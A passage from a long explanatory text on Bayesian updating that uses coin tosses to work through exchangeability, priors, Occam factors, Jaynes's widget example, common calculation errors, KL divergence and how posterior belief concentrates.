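so the prior acts like a record of α earlier heads and β earlier tails. Someone who expects a coin to be close to fair can choose large, equal values.

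| Prior | Forecast after 19 heads in 20 | Forecast after 1,900 heads in 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| α = β = 1 | 90.9% | 95.0% |
| α = β = 10 | 72.5% | 94.6% |
| α = β = 1,000 | 50.4% | 72.5% |
| 99% exactly fair, 1% uniform | 89.3% | 95.0% |

The third row shows a weakness of single beta priors. After 1,900 heads in 2,000 tosses, something is obviously making the coin land heads, but this forecaster still compromises between 1,000 imaginary heads and the 1,900 real ones. The prior in the last row allows for both an ordinary coin, which is exactly fair, and a faulty one, which could have any bias. With this prior, short runs have little effect on the forecast, but strong enough evidence leads the forecaster to abandon the assumption of fairness. Most of the hidden conditions in the earlier lists are either present or absent; for example, a tosser either has control or doesn't. A mixture is therefore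 usually a better model than one smooth curve.

George Pólya's urn gives the same forecasts as a beta prior. It starts with α white balls and β black ones. Each time someone draws a ball, they put it back with another of the same colour. After h white balls in n draws, the urn contains h + α white balls out of n + α + β, so the chance of drawing white is the beta forecast. *Some arithmetic properties of Pólya's urn* (2021) uses de Finetti's theorem to show that every sequence of draws has the same probability as the matching sequence of tosses.

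This is odd, because the urn has no fixed bias to discover. Each draw physically changes the chances of the next one, while a coin toss only gives us evidence about a bias that was already there. Both processes produce any given record with the same probability, so we can't tell from a single record, however long, which process produced it.

### When the order matters

Exchangeability is an unreasonable assumption if each toss can affect the next. In the experiment by Bartoš and colleagues, people started each toss from the side that had just landed up, so any same-side bias made repeats more likely. Suppose the chance of repeating is 60 percent. HHHHTTTT and HTHTHTHT both contain four heads, but the first has six repeats and one change, while the second has seven changes. The first sequence is therefore about 11 (1.5⁶) times as probable as the second.

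In a *Markov chain*, the next result depends only on the latest one. The corresponding judgement is *Markov exchangeability*, which treats two sequences as equally probable if they start with the same result and contain the same number of each kind of step, such as heads to heads or heads to tails. A version of de Finetti's theorem applies here too, as long as the series keeps returning to its starting result. The reasoner then has two unknown biases instead of one, the chance of heads after a head and the chance of heads after a tail.

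The run of 20 tosses with its only tail on the seventh contains 17 steps from heads to heads, one from heads to tails and one from tails to heads. With separate uniform priors on the chance of heads after a head and the chance of heads after a tail, the rule of succession gives 18/20, or 90 percent, for the first and 2/3 for the second. The first estimate is based on 18 observations and the second on only one, so if the next toss is a tail, we know very little about what comes after it.

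The bias can also drift, for example because the tosser improves with practice or the coin slowly bends. Recent tosses are then more informative than old ones. A simple way to allow for this is to reduce the weight of every past toss by 10 percent with each new toss. The weights can never add up to more than 10, so even after a million straight heads, the rule of succession gives the next toss only an 11/12 chance of heads, or about 92 percent. Someone who thinks the bias may change therefore can't become nearly certain of the next toss by watching for longer. How quickly to discount old tosses depends on how fast the bias is likely to move, which is a further hidden condition. Statistical tests can help reveal whether the order of the tosses matters.

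### Learning across several coins

Tosses of two different coins usually aren't exchangeable. We may be willing to reorder each coin's results, but not to swap results between the coins. De Finetti called this judgement *partial exchangeability*, and it leads to a prior over pairs of biases. If the two biases are related under the prior, we can learn about one coin by tossing the other.

A box of coins either contains only ordinary coins or came from a joke shop, in which case half its coins are two-headed. We give the joke shop a prior probability of 1 in 100. We take out a coin, toss it five times and get heads every time. The chance of this was 1 in 32 with an ordinary box and about 52 percent with a joke-shop box, so the likelihood ratio is 16.5 in favor of the joke shop. The probability that the box came from the joke shop rises to about 14 percent, and the probability that this coin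 is two-headed is also about 14 percent.

Then we toss a second coin from the box five times and get five more heads. The probability of a joke-shop box rises to 73 percent. The probability that the first coin is two-headed rises to 71 percent, although we haven't tossed it again. A third, untossed coin has a 37 percent chance of being two-headed, up from 0.5 percent at the start.

De Finetti regarded this as a form of reasoning by analogy. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, notes that the influence of one coin on another soon fades. Once we have tossed the first coin a thousand times, we know almost everything about its bias from those tosses and hardly need the second coin. The other coins matter most when we have only a few tosses of the one we care about.

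To learn how much the coins from a source vary in bias, we need to toss some of them more than once, because one toss per coin can reveal only the average bias. Suppose a bag contains equal numbers of two-headed and two-tailed coins, and we toss each coin once and then discard it. With a large enough bag, the results look just like tosses of fair coins. If we toss each coin twice instead, its two results always match, whereas a fair coin's results match only half the time.

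The same reasoning applies to people, which is why the evidence for a same-side bias weakened when Bartoš and colleagues allowed the bias to vary between tossers.

### Whether the unknown bias is real

De Finetti's theorem has led philosophers to disagree about what a coin's unknown bias is. Some think it is a physical fact about the coin and the tossing, which we gradually discover. Others think it is only a convenient summary of someone's predictions, since the same probabilities follow from judging that the order of the results doesn't affect their probability, without mentioning a bias.

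In *Probability Theory as Logic*, Jaynes calls treating our own uncertainty as a property of things the "mind projection fallacy", and argues that probabilities needn't correspond to physical "propensities". His jar lid example supports him to some extent, since how the lid landed depended on how he threw it. But when he threw it in a particular way, the share of heads was stable and didn't depend on what anybody believed.

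People who agree that probabilities express knowledge can still disagree about who should accept exchangeability. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in his early work, held that rationality requires you to treat the tosses as exchangeable if you have no evidence that their order matters. De Finetti thought exchangeability was a personal judgement that presupposes some knowledge of the situation. As Huttegger explains, de Finetti's view means that the rule of succession is justified only relative to its assumptions. Someone who uses the rule while denying those assumptions is inconsistent, but nothing obliges them to make the assumptions.

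De Finetti's side of this argument is stronger. Someone who knows nothing about a process can't rule out that its results tend to repeat. If they give that possibility even a 1 percent probability, HHHHTTTT becomes more probable than HTHTHTHT, unless they think results are equally likely to tend to alternate. Being certain that the order is irrelevant is therefore a strong belief about how the process works.

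Recent work takes de Finetti's side further by starting from the predictions. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, review methods in which the statistician writes down a rule for forecasting the next observation and never states a prior. A forecasting rule implies a probability for every sequence, because we can multiply the successive forecasts. For coin tosses, those probabilities are exchangeable if the rule meets two conditions at every stage:

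- The forecast depends only on how many heads and tails have come up, and not on their order.
- The rule gives "heads, then tails" the same probability as "tails, then heads" for the next two tosses.

The rule of succession gives the same probability to a head followed by a tail as to a tail followed by a head. After h heads and t tails in n tosses, each order has probability (h + 1)(t + 1)/[(n + 2)(n + 3)]. Under other sensible-looking rules, the order changes the probability. For example, someone might forecast a 50 percent chance of heads on the first toss, and afterwards a chance halfway between 50 percent and the share of heads so far. They would give HHT a probability of 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/32, but HTH only 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 2/32. These forecasts are inconsistent with believing that order is irrelevant, even if the person sincerely believes it.

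When a rule passes, de Finetti's theorem guarantees that it corresponds to a unique prior, even if the forecaster has never thought about one. Fortini and Petrone warn against overinterpreting this result. Suppose someone draws balls one at a time, with replacement, from an urn whose mixture is unknown. The mixture is fixed from the start, and the prior describes only what we know about it, although the mathematics describes an experiment in which chance selects the mixture before the drawing begins. They also caution that the usual description of observations as coming from an unknown distribution may suggest that there is a true one.

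This approach has practical advantages when people can judge a model's forecasts but its thousands of parameters mean nothing individually. However, after 19 heads in 20 tosses, a forecasting rule can give a 91 percent probability of heads on the next toss without containing any information about what caused the run.

Consistent forecasts also don't guarantee that a long-run share of heads exists. Lu (2026), in *One Probability, Two Roles*, separates the probabilities a forecaster uses from those that govern the process. Someone who treats the tosses as exchangeable must be certain that the share of heads will settle down, but it may not. Suppose the coin's chance of heads switches between 80 and 20 percent, and each period is ten times as long as the one before. The share of heads will swing between about 75 and 25 percent forever. A forecaster who knew the schedule could give the correct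 probability for every toss, but there would still be no long-run share.

Lu also observes that even an endless exchangeable series gives us only one draw from the prior. Watching one coin forever would reveal its bias, but not whether our prior described coins in general well. We would need many coins to learn that, just as we needed more than one from the box.

Pólya's urn suggests how the dispute could matter in practice. We can't tell the urn from a coin with an unknown bias by looking at one record, but we can by starting again. Suppose 19 of 20 draws from the urn have been white and 19 of 20 tosses of the coin have been heads. If we return the urn to its original two balls, the chance of white goes back to 50 percent, and the second series may settle on a very different share of white. If the same person tosses the same coin in the same way tomorrow, we should still expect heads about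 91 percent of the time. A fact about the coin or the tossing carries over, and we can find out which by changing one and keeping the other.

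## Computing the update

Once every hypothesis has a prior, we multiply each prior by the hypothesis's likelihood. We then divide each product by the sum of all the products to get the posteriors.

### Nineteen heads in twenty tosses

Suppose we watched all 20 tosses ourselves, so we know no tails were left out, and we consider only three possible biases. We give a prior of 0.9989 to a bias of 0.5, the value for an ordinary coin and toss. We give 0.001 to a bias of 0.75 and 0.0001 to a bias of 0.95.

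A coin with bias b produces one particular sequence of 19 heads and one tail with probability b¹⁹ × (1 − b). For a bias of 0.95, that is 0.377 × 0.05, or about 0.0189. The other two likelihoods are much smaller, so the table gives all three in millionths.

| Bias | Prior | Likelihood (millionths) | Prior × likelihood (millionths) | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.9989 | 0.954 | 0.953 | 24% |
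| 0.75 | 0.001 | 1,057 | 1.057 | 27% |
| 0.95 | 0.0001 | 18,868 | 1.887 | 48% |

The three products add up to 3.896 millionths. Dividing 1.887 by 3.896 gives the 48 percent in the last row, and dividing the other two products by the same total gives the other posteriors.

The run is about 19,800 times as likely with a bias of 0.95 as with a fair coin, but the prior odds of that bias were about 1 to 10,000, so the posterior odds are only 2 to 1 in its favor. In decibels, each head adds 2.8 to the odds and the tail subtracts 10, for a total gain of 43. This raises the odds from −40 to +3.

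So the coin is probably biased, but there is still about a one in four chance that it is fair. For the next toss, we average the three biases using the posteriors as weights:

0.244 × 0.5 + 0.271 × 0.75 + 0.484 × 0.95 ≈ 0.79.

These answers depend heavily on the priors. If we make the prior probability of each biased hypothesis ten times as large, the probability that the coin is fair ends at 3 percent and the chance of another head is 87 percent. If we make those priors a tenth as large, the probability that the coin is fair ends at 76 percent and the chance of another head is 59 percent. Twenty tosses are too few to make people with such different priors agree.

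The rule of succession, which starts from a uniform prior, gives 0.91. Most of the gap between 0.79 and 0.91 comes from the 24 percent probability that we still give to the fair coin. Without the fair coin, the other two hypotheses would predict heads with a probability of 0.88. The rest of the gap comes from the 0.75 hypothesis, which has more than a third of the remaining probability. The uniform prior now leaves only a 2 percent chance that the bias is below 0.75. But it ignores what we know about ordinary coins, so 0.79 is the more sensible forecast for a coin from somebody's pocket.

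We left out the two-headed coin because the one tail rules it out, unless the record is wrong. Suppose we have a 1 in 100 chance of misreading each toss. A two-headed coin would then produce this record with probability 0.99¹⁹ × 0.01, or about 0.0083, roughly 8,700 times the probability for a fair coin. With a prior of one in a million, the two-headed coin would still have a posterior probability of only about 0.2 percent. But if we misread one toss in 20, a two-headed coin would have the same likelihood as a correctly recorded coin with a bias of 0.95, and only their priors would distinguish them.

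### The cost of vagueness

One of our three biases was 0.95, which is suspicious because 95 percent of the tosses were heads. People who doubt a coin usually have no particular bias in mind. If the bias is unknown and every value from 0 to 1 is equally probable, the likelihood is 1/420, as we found earlier. That is about 2,500 times the likelihood for a fair coin, compared with 19,800 times for a bias fixed at 0.95.

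Counting heads makes the difference easier to understand. Twenty tosses can give anything from 0 to 20 heads, and if every bias is equally probable, so are all 21 counts. The unknown-bias hypothesis therefore gave 19 heads a probability of 1/21, or 4.8 percent. A bias of 0.95 gave it 37.7 percent, nearly eight times as much. The vague hypothesis gave 3 heads and 11 heads the same probability as 19, which left less for the result that occurred. Wagenmakers and Matzke (2024) call this the "price of vagueness" in *Bayesian Inference From The Ground Up*.

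The physicist David MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam’s Razor*, splits the likelihood of a vague hypothesis into two parts:

**average likelihood ≈ best-fit likelihood × (posterior width / prior width)**

The best-fit likelihood is 0.0189, the likelihood for the bias that matches the data most closely (0.95). The second part is the range of biases that remain plausible after the run divided by the range we allowed beforehand, which is about 1/8 in our example. MacKay calls it the *Occam factor*, after Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. We can think of the unknown-bias hypothesis as eight narrower hypotheses with equal shares of the prior, of which only one fitted the run.

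Narrowing the range in advance reduces the cost:

| Hypothesis about the bias | Likelihood ratio against a fair coin |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.95 | 19,800 |
| Anywhere from 0.9 to 1 | 15,900 |
| Anywhere from 0.5 to 1 | 5,000 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 2,500 |
| Anywhere from 0 to 0.5 | 1/19 |

Restricting the hypothesis beforehand to biases that favour heads doubles the ratio, because biases below 0.5 contribute almost nothing to the average. A hypothesis restricted to biases that favour tails fits the observations worse than a fair coin does.

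As with the repeating HHT pattern, we can't use the figure of 19,800 if we picked 0.95 to match the run. We should use the ratio for the range of biases we would have accepted. Wagenmakers and Matzke recommend choosing priors before seeing the data, since hindsight can easily influence the choice. The forecast hardly changes here. Someone who gives a prior of 0.001 to an unknown bias and the rest to a fair coin ends up with a 71 percent probability of bias and a 0.79 probability that the next flip is heads.

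The same penalty applies to complicated explanations of any kind. MacKay gives the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 and asks what rule produced it. "Add 4" fits, but so does a cubic rule that takes each number x to −x³/11 + 9x²/11 + 23/11, and would continue with −19.9 and 1043.8. If the first number and the number to be added could each be any whole number from −50 to 50, the hypothesis "add some whole number" gives the sequence a probability of 1/101², or about 1 in 10,000. The cubic hypothesis involves three fractions, each with many possible values, and gives the sequence a probability of about 2.5 in a trillion. The ratio is about forty million to one in favour of adding, even if we start with no preference for simple rules. MacKay acknowledges that this figure depends on the ranges he chose, but the extra fractions would count against the cubic hypothesis under other ranges too.

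A vague hypothesis can also lose to a precise one that fits slightly less well. Wagenmakers and Matzke test whether even and odd digits are equally common in pi. Of the first 100 decimals, 51 are even. Their rival hypothesis allows any share of even digits, with shares near a half more probable. It includes the share that fits perfectly, 51 percent, but spreads its predictions over many others, so the data favour equal shares by 5.3 to 1. If the two hypotheses were equally probable beforehand, equal shares would now have a probability of 84 percent. They consider this a middling result and look for a ratio above 10 or even 20 before calling evidence relatively strong.

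When a coin's bias is small, the result can depend on the range of biases we allow. In January 2002 the *Guardian* reported that a Belgian one-euro coin had come up heads 140 times in 250 spins on its edge. The statistician Barry Blight thought this looked "very suspicious", because an unbiased coin would give a result that extreme less than 7 percent of the time. *More Estimation*, an online textbook chapter, examines whether these spins are evidence of bias. If we give equal weight to every probability of heads from 0 to 1, the spins favour a fair coin by about 2 to 1. If we allow only probabilities from 0.4 to 0.6, they favour a biased coin by about 2 to 1. Even a probability of exactly 0.56, chosen to match the data, would make the spins only 6 times as likely as a fair coin would.

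Some statisticians see this dependence on the prior range as a fatal flaw in the method. Wagenmakers and Matzke answer that it follows from the rules of probability, and that different questions should get different answers. "Could this coin have any bias at all?" and "Is this coin off by a few points?" are different questions, but reporting only one of the two ratios for the euro coin would mislead readers who had the other question in mind. A fair conclusion is that the 250 spins provide very little evidence either way.

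With long runs and large biases, the penalty for vagueness hardly matters. Going from 19 heads in 20 tosses to 1,900 in 2,000 raises it from 9 decibels to 19, because the range of plausible biases becomes ten times narrower. The same change raises the advantage of a 0.95 bias over fairness from 43 decibels to about 4,300.

### Jaynes's machine

With three hypotheses, an observation no longer moves the odds by a fixed amount. *Elementary Hypothesis Testing* illustrates this by returning to the widget inspector, whose box is either one-sixth defective or, with a prior of 1 in 11, one-third defective. Jaynes adds a third hypothesis, with a prior of one in a million (−60 decibels), that something has gone badly wrong with the machine and 99 percent of its widgets are defective.

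The inspector now tests one widget after another, and every one is defective. After seven, the products of prior and likelihood are:

- One-sixth defective: 10/11 × (1/6)⁷ = 3.25 millionths
- One-third defective: 1/11 × (1/3)⁷ = 41.57 millionths
- 99 percent defective: 1/1,000,000 × 0.99⁷ = 0.93 millionths

The odds on the one-third hypothesis against the other two together are 41.57 to 4.18, or about 10 to 1, which is 10 decibels. The following table gives these odds at other points, in decibels.

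| Defective widgets in a row | One-sixth defective | One-third defective | 99% defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +10.0 | −10.0 | −60.0 |
| 3 | +1.0 | −1.0 | −38.9 |
| 5 | −5.1 | +5.0 | −27.1 |
| 7 | −11.2 | +10.0 | −16.8 |
| 9 | −17.9 | +6.6 | −7.1 |
| 10 | −22.1 | +2.2 | −2.4 |
| 11 | −27.5 | −2.4 | +2.4 |
| 12 | −34.0 | −7.1 | +7.1 |
| 15 | −56.5 | −21.3 | +21.3 |

The one-third hypothesis gains about 3 decibels per widget at first, as it did when there were only two hypotheses. Its probability peaks at 91 percent at the seventh widget and then falls, although the inspector keeps finding defective widgets. At the eleventh, the probability of the 99 percent hypothesis, which began at one in a million, passes even odds and reaches 63 percent.

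Comparing the hypotheses in pairs shows why. A defective widget favours one-third over one-sixth by 3 decibels, and 99 percent over one-third by 4.7. At the start, the 99 percent hypothesis is so improbable that one-sixth is the only serious alternative to one-third, so each defective widget makes one-third more probable. Between the seventh and eighth widgets, 99 percent overtakes one-sixth and becomes the main alternative. From then on, each defective widget lowers the evidence for one-third, by an amount that soon approaches 4.7 decibels.

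The one-sixth hypothesis falls by about 3 decibels per widget while the one-third hypothesis is the most probable. Once the 99 percent hypothesis becomes the most probable, around the eleventh widget, the fall steepens towards 7.7 decibels per widget. In effect, we always test a hypothesis against whichever rival is strongest at the time. Jaynes finds this a good approximation whenever the hypotheses are about 10 decibels or more apart, so we can sketch the whole table without the full calculation.

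If we leave out the third hypothesis, the evidence for the one-third hypothesis keeps rising with each defective widget. After 50 in a row it reaches +140 decibels, which puts the hypothesis's probability within one part in 10¹⁴ of 1. But a machine that makes one defective widget in three would produce 50 in a row only about once in 7 × 10²³ attempts. The calculation gives near-certainty because the only alternative makes such a run even less likely. With the third hypothesis included, the evidence for the one-third hypothesis is about −187 decibels.

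Wagenmakers and Matzke give a similar example with dice. Someone throws either a 12-sided die or a 60-sided one and gets 3, 3, 5, 5, 4, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 1. The likelihood ratio is 5¹², or about 244 million, in favour of the 12-sided die. But twelve throws of a 12-sided die would all come up six or lower only once in 4,096 attempts, and anyone looking at these throws would suspect an ordinary six-sided die. A likelihood ratio only compares two hypotheses, so even when it is large, both may fit the data poorly.

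Jaynes compares an inspector who considers only the first two machines to a small child who believes whatever adults say. Adults allow for their information being wrong. He likens the third hypothesis to a fire extinguisher, which we keep ready but seldom use. While the results are ordinary, this hypothesis has almost no effect on the other probabilities because its prior is tiny. Here it became the most probable for the same reason that deception became more probable than chance as an explanation of Mrs Stewart's card guesses.

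The 99 percent hypothesis doesn't easily overtake the one-third hypothesis, however. One good widget sets it back 18 decibels relative to one-third, and it takes about four defective ones to make up the loss. If the share of defective widgets stays below about 79 percent, the 99 percent hypothesis will never pull ahead, however many widgets the inspector tests. Our run of 19 heads also counted heavily against hypotheses that allowed almost no tails.

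The peak at the seventh widget shows the risk of stopping early. An inspector who had decided to accept the one-third hypothesis at +6 decibels would have stopped at the sixth widget and never seen the reversal. A threshold of +20 decibels, or 99 percent, would have prevented the mistake, because the evidence for the hypothesis never got that high. The threshold must apply to the odds against all the alternatives together, because a hypothesis can be 20 decibels ahead of each of a hundred alternatives and still have only an even chance of being true.

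### When agreement lowers confidence

In Jaynes's example the revived hypothesis gives a new answer to the inspector's question, but sometimes a revived hypothesis only shows that our observations can't answer the question. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) describes a hypothetical Roman pot, dug up in Britain, that may have been made there or in Italy. A laboratory test for a trace element found in British clay is positive for 70 percent of British pots and 30 percent of Italian ones. But one pot in 100 came from a workshop that added the element during production, and such pots test positive 90 percent of the time wherever they were made.

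Suppose the two origins are equally probable at the start and every test is positive. The probability that the pot is British rises to 95 percent after five tests. More positive results then lower it, because an ordinary British pot should test negative about three times in ten, so an unbroken run of positives increasingly suggests contamination. After 20 positive tests the probability is 62 percent, and it keeps falling towards 50. If the test still worked slightly on contaminated pots, the probability would drop and then slowly climb again as the weak evidence added up.

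Gunn and colleagues apply the same calculation to witnesses who pick a suspect from a police line-up. They estimate from earlier experiments that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. They assume that witnesses pick the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not, if the line-up is biased, for example because the suspect stands out. If guilt and innocence start out equally probable and 1 percent of line-ups are biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95 percent. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence of guilt than three.

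This assumes the 90 percent figure and that a biased line-up affects every witness. If the police ran it properly for some of them, unanimity would be less suspicious. But the comparison between three witnesses and ten shows that a fault too rare for most people to consider can greatly affect the conclusion. A rule in the Talmud seems to fit this. If all the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, found a defendant guilty of a capital crime, they had to acquit. But the Talmud gives a different reason, which is that the court must delay sentencing in the hope of finding new points for the defence.

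### Common slips

It is easy to count evidence twice. Suppose somebody hears about the 19 heads, becomes suspicious, and decides that a bias of 0.95 has a prior probability of 48 percent. They have already used the run to reach that figure. If they multiply by its likelihoods again, they get 97 percent, which would be the right answer for 38 heads in 40 tosses. The same error occurs if two friends describe the same 20 tosses and we treat their accounts as separate runs.

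The mistake is less obvious when the data come in batches. Wagenmakers and Matzke imagine ten pairs of patients with neck pain. In each pair, one patient gets a chiropractic treatment and the other gets a sham. The real treatment does better in the first five pairs and the sham does better in the last five. We want to compare two hypotheses. The first is that the treatment has no effect, so each has a 50% chance of doing better in any pair. The second is that the real treatment does better at some unknown rate, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

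The first five pairs, all successes, favour the unknown rate over no effect by 5.3 to 1. After those successes, we should expect mostly successes under the unknown-rate hypothesis, and five failures in a row have a probability of only 1/462. With no effect, the probability is 1/32. The last five pairs, all failures, therefore favour no effect by 14.4 to 1, and all ten together favour no effect by 14.4/5.3, or 2.7 to 1. Analysing all ten pairs at once gives the same result. If we went back to the uniform prior for the last five pairs, they would wrongly favour the unknown rate by 5.3 to 1. Multiplying the two ratios would then give 28 to 1 in favour of an effect, even though the ten results are evenly split.

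Another mistake is to mix the probability of a sequence with the probability of a count. For our run, the count is 20 times as probable as the exact sequence, because the tail can fall in any of 20 places. We can use either probability if we use the same one for every hypothesis, since the factor of 20 cancels. If we use the count for the 0.95 bias and the sequence for the others, the likelihood of the 0.95 bias is 20 times too large, and its posterior rises from 48 percent to 95 percent.

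Averaging likelihood ratios is also misleading. In another example from Wagenmakers and Matzke, Kate thinks that two-thirds of pterosaurs have purple wings, and Miruna thinks that one-third do. The two views are equally probable. The next pterosaur's wings will favour one view by 2 to 1, but they are still too far away to see. Kate averages her two possible ratios, 2 and 1/2, gets 1.25, and concludes that the evidence will probably support her view. Miruna does the same and concludes that it will probably support hers. In decibels, the two ratios are +3 and −3, which average to zero.

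Finally, rounding a small prior to zero breaks Cromwell's rule. If we had rounded the three priors in the running example to 99.9, 0.1 and 0 percent, we would have eliminated the hypothesis that ended up most probable. The fair coin's posterior probability would have been 47 percent instead of 24, and the probability of another head would have been 63 percent instead of 79. Rounding to whole percentages would have left only the fair coin.

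A computer can round a very small probability to zero without anyone noticing. A particular sequence of 2,000 fair coin tosses has a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁰², which is too small for the usual number format, so the program stores it as zero. Adding logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities avoids the problem. In decibels, the same probability is about −6,021.

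## How belief concentrates as observations accumulate

After 19 heads in 20 tosses, a bias of 0.5 had a probability of 24 percent, 0.75 had 27 percent and 0.95 had 48 percent. If the next 20 tosses also give 19 heads, each likelihood is squared, and nearly all the probability moves to a bias of 0.95.

| Tosses | Heads | Bias 0.5 | Bias 0.75 | Bias 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.89% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
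| 20 | 19 | 24% | 27% | 48% |
| 40 | 38 | 1 in 40,000 | 3% | 97% |
| 60 | 57 | 1 in 800 million | 0.2% | 99.8% |

This gathering of probability on one hypothesis, or a narrow range of them, is called *concentration*. Each set of 20 tosses adds the same 12.5 decibels of evidence between 0.95 and 0.75, which takes the odds from −10 to +2.5, then to +15 and +27.5. The prior is added only once, so its share of the total shrinks as the run grows.

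### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

Real runs aren't this regular, but they are regular on average. Suppose the true bias is 0.95. Each head adds 1.03 decibels to the odds of 0.95 against 0.75, and each tail subtracts 6.99. Heads come up 95 percent of the time, so the average gain per toss is

0.95 × 1.03 − 0.05 × 6.99 ≈ 0.63 decibels.

This average is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* of the rival from the truth. For a true bias p and a rival bias q, it is

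**D = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))**

and taking ten times the base-10 logarithm gives the answer in decibels. For observations with more than two possible results, there is one such term for each result.

D is never negative, and it is zero only when the two hypotheses give every result the same probability. The proof uses the fact that the natural logarithm of x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Put x = q/p for heads and x = (1 − q)/(1 − p) for tails, weight the two by their true probabilities, and add them:

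p ln(q/p) + (1 − p) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) ≤ (q − p) + ((1 − q) − (1 − p)) = 0.

The left-hand side is −D in natural logarithms, so D is at least zero. Any single toss can be evidence for the wrong hypothesis, but on average the evidence favours the true one.

The divergence D depends on which hypothesis is true. If the bias is 0.75 and the rival is 0.95, the average gain is 0.98 decibels per toss, up from 0.63 when the two are swapped, because tails come up five times as often as the rival predicts. If the rival rules out something that can happen, as a two-headed coin rules out tails, D is infinite and a single tail disproves the rival.

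We can prove that belief concentrates on the truth if the list of hypotheses is finite and includes the true one with a prior above zero, the tosses are independent under each hypothesis, and no rival gives the same probabilities as the truth. After n tosses, the log odds of the truth against any one rival are the log prior odds plus the sum of n log likelihood ratios. By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent results of the same kind approaches its expected value, which here is D. The sum therefore grows without limit, roughly as n × D, while the prior term stays fixed, so each rival's odds against the truth shrink towards zero. Because there are finitely many rivals, the total of these odds also shrinks towards zero, and the posterior probability of the truth approaches 1.

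The rival with the smallest divergence lasts longest. By the fortieth toss, nearly all the remaining doubt in our example concerns the bias of 0.75. (If the true bias isn't on the list at all, belief still concentrates, but on the wrong hypothesis.)

### How many tosses it takes

The number of tosses needed is the required evidence divided by D. In the running example, the odds of 0.95 against 0.75 start at 1 to 10. Raising them to 100 to 1 takes 30 decibels of evidence, so we need 30/0.626, or about 48, tosses.

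The next table gives the average number of tosses needed to change the odds by a factor of 100, or 20 decibels.

| True bias | Rival | Decibels per toss | Tosses for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.01 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 2.15 | 9 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 32 |
| 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 70 |
| 0.55 | 0.5 | 0.022 | 920 |
| 0.51 | 0.5 | 0.00087 | 23,000 |
| 0.501 | 0.5 | 0.0000087 | 2,300,000 |

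For a bias close to a half, the number of tosses needed to detect it is about 2.3/d², where d is the distance of the bias from 0.5. Halving d quadruples that number. A same-side bias of 50.8 percent would take about 36,000 tosses, which is why a test of it needed so many.

A low prior slows the inference much less than a small bias does. When the rival hypothesis is a fair coin, starting from one in a million instead of even odds adds only 28 tosses if the coin's true chance of heads is 0.95, but 69,000 if it is 0.51.

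These are averages, and luck can change them a lot. When we compare 0.95 with 0.75, thirty straight heads are enough to gain 30 decibels, but each tail takes about seven more heads to make up. The chance of having gained the full 30 decibels is only 57 percent after 48 tosses, and 96 percent after 92. With a coin whose bias is 0.51, there is still about a 1 in 15 chance that the results favour the fair coin after 23,000 tosses. A 95 percent chance of a hundredfold likelihood ratio takes about 65,000 tosses.

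The philosopher James Hawthorne's *likelihood ratio convergence theorem*, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, gives a guarantee for finite runs without using priors. Its first part covers rival hypotheses that rule out an outcome the true hypothesis allows. If each of m independent tests has at least a chance δ of producing such an outcome, the chance of refuting the rival is at least 1 − (1 − δ)ᵐ. For example, if a coin lands heads 95 percent of the time, the chance of getting a tail, and so refuting the hypothesis that the coin is two-headed, is 64 percent within 20 tosses and 99 percent within 90.

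The second part deals with rivals that rule out nothing the true hypothesis allows. After n independent tests, the chance that the evidence favours the truth by more than 1/ε to 1 is greater than

1 − (1/n) × (log γ)² / (D + (log ε)/n)²

where the logarithms are to base 2, D is the average divergence per test, and n is large enough that D exceeds −(log ε)/n. The number γ limits how strongly one result can count against the rival. Every result must be at least γ times as probable under the rival as under the truth, and γ itself must be below about 0.135.

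The bound is very conservative. For our biases of 0.95 and 0.75, it guarantees a 95 percent chance of a thousandfold likelihood ratio only after about 4,000 tosses, although 92 are enough. Anyone with two specific hypotheses can calculate the exact chance instead. The theorem is useful because it covers all such pairs in advance and allows different kinds of tests, so a few tosses, a weighing and a look at the coin's edge can all count towards the same total. It also allows people to revise their priors along the way, provided they don't lower the true hypothesis's probability towards zero too quickly.

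### When the bias could be anything

If the bias can be any number from 0 to 1, the proof for a finite list no longer applies. There are infinitely many other values, some arbitrarily close to the true one, so no single value will become much more plausible than those nearest to it. The most we can hope for is that the posterior concentrates in every interval around the true bias, however narrow.

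Joseph Doob proved in 1949 that belief concentrates around the true hypothesis under very general conditions. Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, gives a full proof. Given the hypothesis, the observations must be independent and come from the same process, and any two hypotheses must assign different probabilities to some observable event. Then, if the true hypothesis is drawn at random from the prior, the posterior will concentrate around it with probability 1.

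For any statement about the bias, we expect the probability after the next toss to equal, on average, the current probability. A sequence with this property that stays between 0 and 1 must converge. By the law of large numbers, an endless series of tosses would reveal the bias, so the probability of any statement about the bias must converge to 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.

The theorem's weakness is its assumption that the truth is drawn from the prior. It guarantees that the posterior concentrates correctly except, possibly, for a set of biases with prior probability zero, and that set can be enormous. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of someone who starts out certain that an unknown quantity is zero. The theorem applies to this person only because every value they can't learn had prior probability zero. The theorem also doesn't identify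 the exceptions, which *Posterior Consistency in Parametric Models via a Tighter Notion of Identifiability* (2025) calls a major drawback. Miller accepts this criticism but thinks the dogmatic prior example misses the point, since a well-chosen prior leaves very few exceptions.

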